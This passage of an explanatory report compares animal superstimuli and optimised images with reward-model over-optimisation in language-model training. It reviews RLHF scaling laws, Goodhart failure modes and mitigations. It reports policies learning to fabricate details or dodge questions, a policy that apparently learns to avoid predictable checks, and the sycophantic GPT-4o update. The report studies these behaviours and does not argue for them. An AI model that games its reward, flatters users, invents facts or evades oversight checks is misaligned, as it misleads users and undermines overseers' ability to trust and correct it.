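### Familiar features in mouse vision

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, also used a model to search for images, but the images looked less alien. In each of five mice, they recorded over 2,000 cells in the primary visual cortex, which handles an early stage of vision, while showing the mouse about 5,000 photographs. Overnight they trained a network to predict the responses, then used activation maximisation to design an image for each of 150 cells. Over the following days they showed these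 images to the same mice.

In one mouse, the researchers compared each cell's designed image with the best match from 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the same size and position and adjusted for contrast. The designed image drew a stronger response from 114 of the 150 cells. The difference was significant for 52 of these, while 11 other cells responded significantly more to the photograph.

The designed images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, and often closely resembled the best patches from photographs. But according to the model, only about 2 of the 5,000 patches would typically produce more than three quarters of the response to the designed image.

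Some changes to the image that most excites a cell weaken its response far more than others, even when the changes are smaller. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, a 2026 study, designed varied images that still strongly excited the same mouse cell. Random alterations of the cell's best image excited it only 55 per cent as much as the designed images did, despite differing less from the best image pixel by pixel.

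### Textures, objects and the shape of the peak

The choice of generator also affects the result, since a search can find only the images its generator can make. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared two generators, one that tends to make textures and one that makes realistic objects. They ran a search with each generator at the same time on the same monkey cells. The table shows how often each search significantly increased firing in the primary visual cortex (V1), V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex.

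| Area | Texture search succeeded | Object search succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In the inferotemporal cortex, textures and objects ended up producing similar firing rates. The two images for a cell could look very different but share a small feature, such as a curved brown edge that formed a bird's neck in one of them. Artificial networks, by contrast, responded more to optimised textures than to objects at every layer, including the last, where units represent whole objects.

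Wang and Ponce then varied the object images in many directions to test whether the cells' preferences were peaked or open-ended. After searches that had greatly increased firing, 52 per cent of the response curves with a significant effect had a peak in the middle, and 12 per cent rose or fell steadily. After less successful searches, 25 per cent had a peak in the middle and 36 per cent rose or fell steadily. Peaked curves are expected after a successful search, which is likely to end near a peak. But the comparison shows that a response can look open-ended just because the test stopped short of the peak, which was also a problem in the experiment with cichlids and snail shells.

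### From cell activity to what people see

None of these animal experiments tested whether an image led the animal to make a bad choice. A single cell has no goal comparable to the survival of a gull's offspring. Behaviour also depends on many cells, so stronger firing in one may not change what an animal does.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks to alter pictures of animals. They showed people each altered picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The largest alterations in the main tests amounted to changing each colour value by about 8 per cent of its range.

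Alterations designed using a standard network barely affected people's answers. With alterations designed using an adversarially trained network, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. Blending in part of a real picture from that category, with the same limit on the size of the change, did not have this effect.

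These answers were wrong only in that they didn't match the original picture. If the alterations give a dog some of the visible features of a bird, "bird" may be a reasonable answer, especially when people have to pick one of nine categories after a brief look. The experiment measured perception, so it can't show whether people preferred the altered pictures.

In *Visual Persuasion* (2026), people were substantially more likely to choose optimised versions of images than the originals. But one of the main optimisation methods had no statistically significant advantage over a single round of AI editing. The study doesn't establish that the choices were harmful.

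### Exaggeration and unconstrained responses

An optimised image may produce a strong response because it exaggerates a feature that already affects the response to natural images, as a giant egg does. It may also contain a combination of features that the receiver never encountered, so neither training nor evolution corrected the response to it, as in the small evolved networks of the 1990s.

The mouse images seem closer to exaggeration, because patches of ordinary photographs contain similar features. Nguyen's fooling images depend much more on unfamiliar combinations, although details such as the baseball stitching came from real objects. The monkey images are harder to classify because some of their familiar features may have come from the photographs used to train the generator.

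*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) compared activity inside a network when it processed natural images and images optimised for the same class. The optimised images activated different units between the network's input and output. Even a recognisable optimised image can therefore get its high score through unusual processing, which people can't detect just by looking at the image.

Optimised images still carry some information about how a network treats ordinary ones. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that excited part of a network, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. People were right 82 per cent of the time after seeing optimised images and 92 per cent after seeing natural ones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

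## Policies trained against learned reward models, 2017 to 2026

Most researchers who optimised images wanted to learn what a network or a brain cell responds to. AI developers run a similar search for a practical purpose, training a model, called the policy, until its outputs score highly with a reward model.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version of the method. In traditional reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward from its environment and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Many tasks have no such reward, so in the 2017 method a person compares two short stretches of the agent's behaviour and chooses the better one. A network then learns a reward that fits those choices.

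### From comparisons to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used the method to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The published data contain about 65,000 such comparisons.

The reward model was itself a language model, with an extra output that scored each summary with a single number. If one summary scores D points more than another, the model predicts that a person will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᴰ). Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and two points give 88 per cent. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probabilities it assigns to the choices people made.

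Although trained only on Reddit posts, the larger of the two main reward models agreed with labellers on summaries of news articles 66.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9 per cent). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary and made it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4 per cent of the time, while the reward model preferred it only 62.6 per cent of the time.

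### Raising the score, and measuring how far the policy has moved

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy generates n answers to the same question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights after each batch of answers to make high-scoring answers more likely, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps.

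Training against a reward model moves a policy's outputs away from those that people judged. Labellers compared answers that the starting policy tended to write. An answer that it wrote once in 10,000 attempts was probably missing from the comparisons, but training can make it common if the reward model scores it highly. The reward model is then scoring text for which it had little or no data on what people prefer.

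Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far a policy drifts from its starting point during training. For each output sampled from the trained policy, they divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, measured in nats. It is zero if the policy has not changed. If the policy now always gives an answer that it used to give half the time, the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If it used to give that answer once in 1,000 times, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats.

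During training, a KL penalty subtracts from an answer's score β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start. If β is 0.05, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.05 × log 100, or 0.23 points. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's summaries varied and to keep them similar to those the reward model had learned from.

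To test what happens when the penalty is too weak, they also trained several policies against an early reward model with penalties of different strengths, then asked people to compare the resulting summaries with ones written by the posts' authors. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

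### A gold model in place of people

Measuring this decline precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model, treating that score as the answers' true quality.

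They found that the gold score follows a simple curve. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted to each proxy, the gain in gold score is

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n selection
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples. The example in the table uses a = 1 and b = 0.25. Gao and colleagues found no exact law for the proxy score, but it eventually rose roughly linearly with d, so the example assumes that it equals 1.2d.

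| d | Samples per question | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 4.8 | 0 |

True reward peaks at d = 2. Choosing the highest-scoring of 22,000 answers gives a true reward no higher than choosing the highest-scoring of six, even though the proxy score rises steadily as the number of answers grows.

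With the same two constants, the formula for reinforcement learning doesn't peak until d is about 20, a KL divergence of roughly 400 nats. This isn't a forecast, because the fitted constants differ between the methods, but reinforcement learning did use far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement. Some of its changes to the policy raise the KL divergence without affecting either score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

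Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n selection using data for up to 1,000 samples per question, and it predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so true reward peaked later and higher. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

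The same reinforcement-learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality and found that this curve had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of human judges, which limits what their results can show. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels may share its blind spots, and a policy that exploits a shared blind spot would appear to be improving. The design also leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a test with people, so the general shape doesn't depend on the gold model, but the exact formulas come from the artificial setting.

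### How much the amount of feedback matters

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More data helped beyond that point, but they couldn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their formula, the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

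The formula comes from treating training as a choice among many random draws. A policy can't reliably pick a better answer than the best one identified in its data, and the best of M draws from a normal distribution improves only as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Raising M from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 41 per cent. A developer who increases the KL budget well beyond log M gains nothing and risks over-optimisation.

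Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxy models of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. Such a ceiling explains why improvement stops, but not why true reward then falls, because a policy that had reached its ceiling would stay there.

### Why true reward falls

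Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal failure. They suggest that the policy's outputs moved beyond the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would also give high scores to answers that are far too long. Regression to the mean can't explain the fall, because with independent, normally distributed noise the true reward would have kept rising.

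In the worked example, the proxy score of 2.4 at d = 2 exceeds the true reward by 1.4. On Gao and colleagues' interpretation, 0.4 of this gap is regressional, because the proxy's slope of 1.2 is steeper than a, and the other 1.0 comes from the b term, which they regard as mostly extremal. At d = 3, the regressional part is 0.6 and the b term's contribution is 2.25. They inferred this division from the shape of the curves and did not examine which high-scoring answers lay outside the proxy's training data.

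*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a different cause, the size of the reward model's rarest errors. It defines the score as the true value plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score enormously while staying close to the starting policy, so a KL penalty won't prevent this.

To see why, suppose that for the starting policy the chance of an error above t is 1/t², which is a heavy tail. The table compares this with a normal error of standard deviation 1.

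| How a policy raises its average score by at least 10 | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 output in 100 has an error above 1,000 | 0.08 | about 5,000 |
| 1 output in 100,000 has an error above 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | about 5 million |

If the reward model's error has a heavy tail, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the original policy approaches zero, by making larger errors more rarely. Nearly all its outputs are the same as before, so their average quality hardly changes. If the error is normally distributed, huge errors are so improbable under the original policy that producing them even occasionally requires an immense KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is also light-tailed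 but has no upper limit.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary generated text were close to a normal distribution. A directed search for high-scoring text also found nothing that would raise a policy's average score by much. Producing the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have added about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. The search couldn't cover every possible text, but on this evidence heavy tails don't explain over-optimisation in reward models of this kind.

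Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't make true reward fall, but it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent of quality. In their example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly. For answers within one standard deviation of average, it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. About one answer in 800 is then middling but scores above 6, while only one in a billion has a true quality above 6. Selecting the very highest scores would therefore yield almost nothing but middling answers, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

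Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe a similar effect for questions with a right answer. Best-of-n selection succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, selection helps with a few samples, when the averages matter most. With many samples, the top score comes from the extremes, and a wrong answer tends to get it because wrong answers' scores are more spread out.

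If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the best wrong answer scores as high as the best right one at roughly n = exp(m²/2s²) samples, where m is the difference between the averages and s is the difference between the standard deviations. With m = 1, that is about 23 samples if s = 0.4 and about 270,000 if s = 0.2. A developer who doesn't know the standard deviations precisely therefore can't tell whether the turning point is close or far beyond any practical number of samples.

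Every answer in this model comes from the unchanged starting policy, and each distribution keeps its shape throughout. The true reward can fall just because the sample is large enough of the kind of answer the reward model already scores inaccurately, so a decline alone doesn't show that the outputs have left the natural range.

### Low average error is no guarantee

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains why a good test result doesn't guarantee a good policy. The test averages errors over the outputs people compared, but optimisation concentrates on whichever outputs the reward model overrates most.

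Suppose a reward model scores 9,999 of every 10,000 outputs perfectly, with true values between 0 and 5, and gives the other one 10 points although it is worthless. The average error is only 0.001 points, and a test with a few thousand comparisons could easily miss the bad output. A policy that maximises the score will produce only that output. Its KL divergence from the starting policy will be just log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, about the same as from choosing the best of 27,000 samples.

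Held-out accuracy can also be a poor guide to which of several reward models to use. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench2, a public test of reward models, was negatively correlated with the policy's gain in true reward during training. Accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy was a better guide. Some errors can even help. If a reward model gives a mediocre output a mediocre score, the policy can get stuck producing it, so an error that lowers the score can be useful.

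### Errors the reward model makes on ordinary answers

The most detailed recent study suggests that policies exploit faults the reward model already shows on ordinary text. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies against reward models from each family. They estimated true quality by averaging the scores of two much larger reward models, and checked this estimate with other language models acting as judges. All the scores were on a common scale, so they could calculate how much of a rise in proxy score had no matching rise in quality.

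By the end of training, that share was between 41 and 66 per cent. Yet true quality levelled off, falling at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs. When Wang and colleagues weakened the penalty in an exploratory run, quality fell further.

Wang and colleagues tested what the policies had learned by asking them factual questions and questions about studies, laws, novels and towns that don't exist.

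| Policy | Trained against | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Nothing yet | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | Nothing yet | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen reward model | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen reward model | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama reward model | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama reward model | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model's scores distinguished true statements from false ones, but the two models rewarded different kinds of answers. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and policies trained against it made things up almost every time. The Llama model gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and policies trained against it mostly explained how to look something up without answering. The Llama policy trained this way answered 2 per cent of the factual questions correctly, down from 35 per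 cent before.

The Qwen reward model already scored invented details too highly in the untrained policies' answers. Those answers resembled the ones it had learned from, so the error lay within the natural range, and training the policies made it common. Formatting, by contrast, explained none of the undeserved score early in the training of the Qwen policy against the Qwen reward model, but 35 per cent by the end. Best-of-n selection, which can only choose among the starting policy's answers, showed no such effect.

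Sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user suggests, did not increase. The reward models neither penalised nor favoured wrong answers that echoed the user, so agreeing more often would not have raised the policies' reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that training will amplify the faults a reward model favours and leave in place those it neither favours nor penalises.

The policies had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Part of the pattern does appear in three series of public models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Heavy formatting became more common in these models after preference training, and stayed level in the next stage, which used automatic checks of correctness.

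*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy trained against it apologised more and more until the training run collapsed.

### Penalties, ensembles and pessimism

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move but doesn't make the score more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the policy's true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar view and recommends combining limits on the policy's movement with changes to the score.

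One such change is to train several reward models and compare their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance. Suppose three models give one answer 5, 5 and 2 points and give another 3.5 each. The first answer scores higher by the average, 4 to 3.5. The second scores higher if we take the lowest score, 3.5 to 2, or subtract half the variance from the average, 3.5 to 3. The last two rules are pessimistic because disagreement among the models counts against an answer.

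Disagreement between reward models is most useful far from the training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained two reward models on the same gold labels and measured how closely their disagreement tracked true quality. There was almost no correlation for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong one for strange answers generated to exploit one of the models (−0.70). A penalty on disagreement can therefore deter a policy from strange outputs, but among ordinary ones it mainly adds noise. It also can't catch a mistake that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers.

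*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives pessimism theoretical support. It proves that a correctly designed penalty for uncertainty beats plain best-of-n selection in a simplified model where reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Developers often train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons before training it further on its own outputs, and they keep the first stage cautious with a strong pull towards the policy's starting point. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), however, found cases where a stronger pull made the policy exploit the reward model more in the second stage, although developers assume it makes that stage safer.

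A developer using best-of-n selection can stop sampling sooner to limit over-optimisation. Yano and colleagues estimate when to stop by fitting two overlapping normal curves to the scores and treating the higher-scoring curve as the right answers. This method needs no answer key, but it assumes that right answers score higher on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead tunes how strongly the selection favours high scores, which clearly outperformed ordinary best-of-n selection in its tests.

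### Training the reward model on its own mistakes

Bukharin and colleagues also looked for a reward model's mistakes before a policy could exploit them. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking policy, rewarding it for answers that the target model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. The attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. The successful answers included some with no punctuation and some with random text in the middle.

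The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and policies could train against the improved model for three times as many steps before quality suffered. By contrast, the digit network that Nguyen and colleagues retrained on fooling images was still easy to fool after 15 rounds. However, the attack finds only answers on which the two reward models disagree, so it would miss faults common to both.

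Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. This widens the range of outputs that people have judged, so the reward model has to extrapolate less. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b d log k to the true reward. Going from one round to two would add as much true reward as going from two to four.

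Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, true reward collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and every version of the method they tried still showed some over-optimisation after four.

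The details of the method made a large difference. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Averaging successive reward models was no better than using only the latest, although combining models worked much better when they were larger. Wolf and colleagues also had to restart the policy from its original state each round, because policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model.

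Developers can also check some outputs against a more trustworthy "gold" score during training. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score of randomly chosen answers with the gold score, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. They made the penalty smaller when checks were more frequent, so that the expected penalty stayed the same. Checking 20 per cent of answers worked better than checking 2 per cent, and rare checks with severe penalties hardly helped. When a fixed rule instead selected suspicious-looking answers for checking, slightly more answers than expected fell just short of triggering a check, which suggests that a policy can learn to avoid predictable checks.

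### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product was an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

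OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. A 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had attributed the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback.

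Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the update's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The user trial was a weak check on the new signal because both measured much the same thing, whether people liked the answers at the time, so the trial could not reveal a bias they shared.

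The episode shows that a learned proxy can damage a widely used product and that the usual tests can miss the damage. It is much weaker evidence that a proxy fails when pushed to extremes, because OpenAI published no measurements of how quality changed as the score rose or how far the update moved the model from its earlier state. The company had also changed the mixture of signals, so the model may have been following a worse proxy rather than pushing the old one too far. Users can prefer flattery in ordinary conversations, so the new signal may have been misleading from the start. In that case, the closest parallel is the Qwen reward model's preference for invented details, which existed before training began and which training then amplified.

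## How closely the animal and machine cases match

When a developer trains a policy against a reward model, the reward model corresponds to the gull, because it scores the policy's outputs. The policy and the algorithm that adjusts it correspond to the experimenter who makes the eggs.

| Role | Dummy-egg experiment | Training against a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Gull | Reward model |
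| What shaped the receiver | Natural selection | People's comparisons of answers |
| Input | Egg | Answer |
| Maker of the input | Experimenter | Policy and training algorithm |
| Goal | Surviving chicks | Answers people would approve of on reflection |

Over many seasons, Baerends's group used gulls' choices to design, by hand, an egg that gulls preferred to their own. This resembles optimisation against a reward model, because the group adjusted an input to get a stronger response from its receiver. The comparison is an interpretation, since neither the gull researchers nor the AI researchers set out to make it.

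### Two analogies that use the same food

A better-known argument also starts from human appetites, but it compares evolution to the trainer and a person eating ice cream to the trained AI. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people ended up wanting sugar and fat for their own sake, so an AI might also end up wanting something its developers never intended. Unlike this argument, the comparison with gulls makes no claim about what a trained agent wants, because a reward model can overrate an answer whether or not the policy wants anything.

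*Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, fits the comparison with gulls. It describes a candy bar as matching taste buds that evolved among hunter-gatherers, but with a taste that "wasn't in the training dataset". The taste buds are the receiver, and companies competing for customers make the extreme input. Yudkowsky suggests that a company might win half of a competitor's customers by making its video game 5 per cent more addictive, and that companies have no equally strong incentive to make tasty food healthy.

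In a 2025 book with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky uses ice cream in the other way. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) summarises the book as arguing that nobody could easily have predicted that people would come to enjoy ice cream, or that peacocks would grow huge tails, and that it is just as hard to predict what a powerful AI will do after training.

Evidence for one analogy is not evidence for the other. The two are easy to confuse because the person with the candy bar appears in both, first as the judge of an input and then as the product of training. Gao and colleagues' curves show a reward model's score diverging from quality, but they don't show that the policy had acquired the goal of getting a high score.

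Most criticism of the evolution analogy concerns the version about wants. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues that each brain keeps learning throughout life, so hunter-gatherers and modern people are two separate training runs on different data, rather than one system trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one.

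Pope also points out that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Death erases everything the brain learned, except what culture passes on. AI training has no such gap between an outer and an inner process. Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make the related point that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an organism learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every parameter of a network.

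In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that people inherit circuits that respond to sugar and fat, and learn to seek out ice cream after eating it and finding it rewarding. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. One reader asked whether this just meant using the true reward function. Another thought Yudkowsky would tell basically the same story about ice cream, with one exception.

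*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's broader claim that once we understand why human abilities took off, we have no reason to cite evolution when forecasting AI. It argues that this standard would require us to discard most arguments from comparable cases.

Pope's distinction is a good reason to doubt predictions about what an AI will want that rest on human evolution alone, but it barely weakens the comparison between reward models and gulls. A reward model with fixed weights is one trained system that meets inputs unlike its training data, which Pope says modern people are not. The critics also accept that such failures happen. Pope acknowledges that developers often don't know the exact details of a learned reward function, and Barnett and colleagues list sycophancy and reward hacking among the most plausible risks from future AI.

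### Six cases side by side

The table applies the three questions from the opening section to six cases. It also shows who searches for the extreme input and whether anything can correct the receiver. The researchers who studied these cases did not classify them together, so this classification is an interpretation of their results.

| Case | Does the response rise beyond the natural range? | Does the goal suffer? | Did selection on the cue produce the input? | Who searches? | Can the receiver be corrected? |
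|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy egg | Yes, for size | Yes, but a dummy of any size fails to hatch | Only in the experiment | Experimenters | Slowly, by evolution |
| Túngara frog's chuck | Disputed for the females' ancestors | Nobody has shown it | Yes | Males, through mutation and female choice | Slowly, by evolution |
| Beetle and bottle | Unknown, as the test included no females | Yes, for males that stay | No | Nobody | Slowly, by evolution |
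| Engineered food | For fat with carbohydrate, probably; for sweetness, it peaks | Weight rose in one trial and fell in another | Yes | Food companies | Partly, by learning and regulation |
| Optimised image | Yes | Networks mislabel it; a single brain cell has no comparable goal | Yes | Search algorithms | Networks partly, by retraining |
| Reward model | Yes | Often, though quality sometimes just levels off | Yes | Training algorithm | Partly, by retraining |

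The third column combines two outcomes that El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Pushing the proxy further is useless for the goal in their weak form of Goodhart's law and harmful in their strong form. The small Qwen and Llama policies whose quality levelled off while their scores rose are close to the weak form. The policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments show the strong form, because their quality fell. No animal study in this report tracks the goal along the whole response gradient, so the reward-model experiments are better evidence of a decline than the animal studies.

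### Extremal, adversarial or accidental

By Garrabrant's criterion, a failure counts as Goodhart's law only if the proxy is large because someone is optimising for it. The beer bottle that attracts beetles doesn't count, because brewers made it for beer drinkers and its effect on beetles was accidental. Roads and lit bridges that attract mayflies don't count for the same reason. An accidental cue can still be extreme, as with black plastic that polarises light strongly, but nothing keeps making it stronger. If a brewery redesigned its bottles, the new ones would be no more likely to attract beetles than the old ones.

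The dummy egg meets the criterion in one sense, because the gulls' choices guided its design. The experiment shows an open-ended preference, which is one part of extremal failure. It doesn't show the failure itself, because no dummy hatches, whatever its size. Female choice helped to spread the frog's chuck, but nobody has shown that females do worse by choosing it, so it can't yet be called a failure of any kind.

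Engineered food can be both extremal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant note that someone who exploits a proxy to serve a different goal can do so by creating extremal effects. If a company seeking sales finds an unusually attractive mixture of fat and carbohydrate, and the mixture harms the buyer, the case fits both descriptions. Soft, dense food is harder to call extremal, because its cues are too weak rather than too strong.

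Optimised images are extremal when the search leaves the range of ordinary photographs and the network's labels stop making sense. They are also adversarial if the person searching wants the network to be wrong. The images that researchers evolved to excite monkey neurons are neither, because the neurons had no goal for the images to defeat.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues blamed the over-optimisation of reward models mainly on extremal failure. They did not expect their results to include adversarial failure, in which a policy actively manipulates the proxy, because their models were not capable enough. They warned that their formulas might break down for models capable of it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of AI systems exploiting their reward functions and surroundings, finds that large general-purpose models often give an optimiser more sophisticated tools for the same exploits.

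Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions would allow the adversarial label even for a weak policy. They describe a "non-causal cobra effect", in which someone gives an agent an incentive tied to a metric, and the agent's own selection then produces extremal failure. A developer who rewards a policy for its score creates such an incentive, so on this reading nearly all extremal over-optimisation of a reward model is also adversarial. Gao and colleagues' narrower use is more helpful here, because it separates a policy that happens to find high-scoring answers from one that works out how the reward model assigns scores and deliberately exploits it.

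Some reward-model failures are not extremal. The Qwen reward model, for example, prefers invented details even in ordinary answers. Gao and colleagues describe another possible non-extremal failure, which they class as causal. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no more informative.

Whether a failure is regressional or extremal affects what a developer should test. Checking more ordinary answers can reveal a fault in how the reward model scores them, but it may reveal nothing about an extremal fault. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates regressional failure to interpolation (estimating within the range of the data) and extremal failure to extrapolation (estimating beyond it). Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

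### One mechanism for signals and software

John and colleagues argue that sexual signals, school tests, company targets and machine learning share one mechanism, which they call proxy failure. In their account, a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. In sexual selection, the choosing sex is the regulator and members of the displaying sex are the agents. In AI, the agents are the possible strategies or outcomes that compete to score well on an objective function. An agent in this sense needs no intentions, so a mutation that makes a male redder and an update that makes a policy's answers longer can play the same role.

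Pressure towards failure arises when scoring well has consequences for the agents and they can raise the proxy without advancing the goal as much. Female guppies, like females of many other species, prefer males with carotenoid colours. Some male fish make other pigments, which may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that intensify the colour without extra pigment. Females can't always tell what produces a male's red colour. A policy that earns points through heavy formatting similarly raises its score without improving the content.

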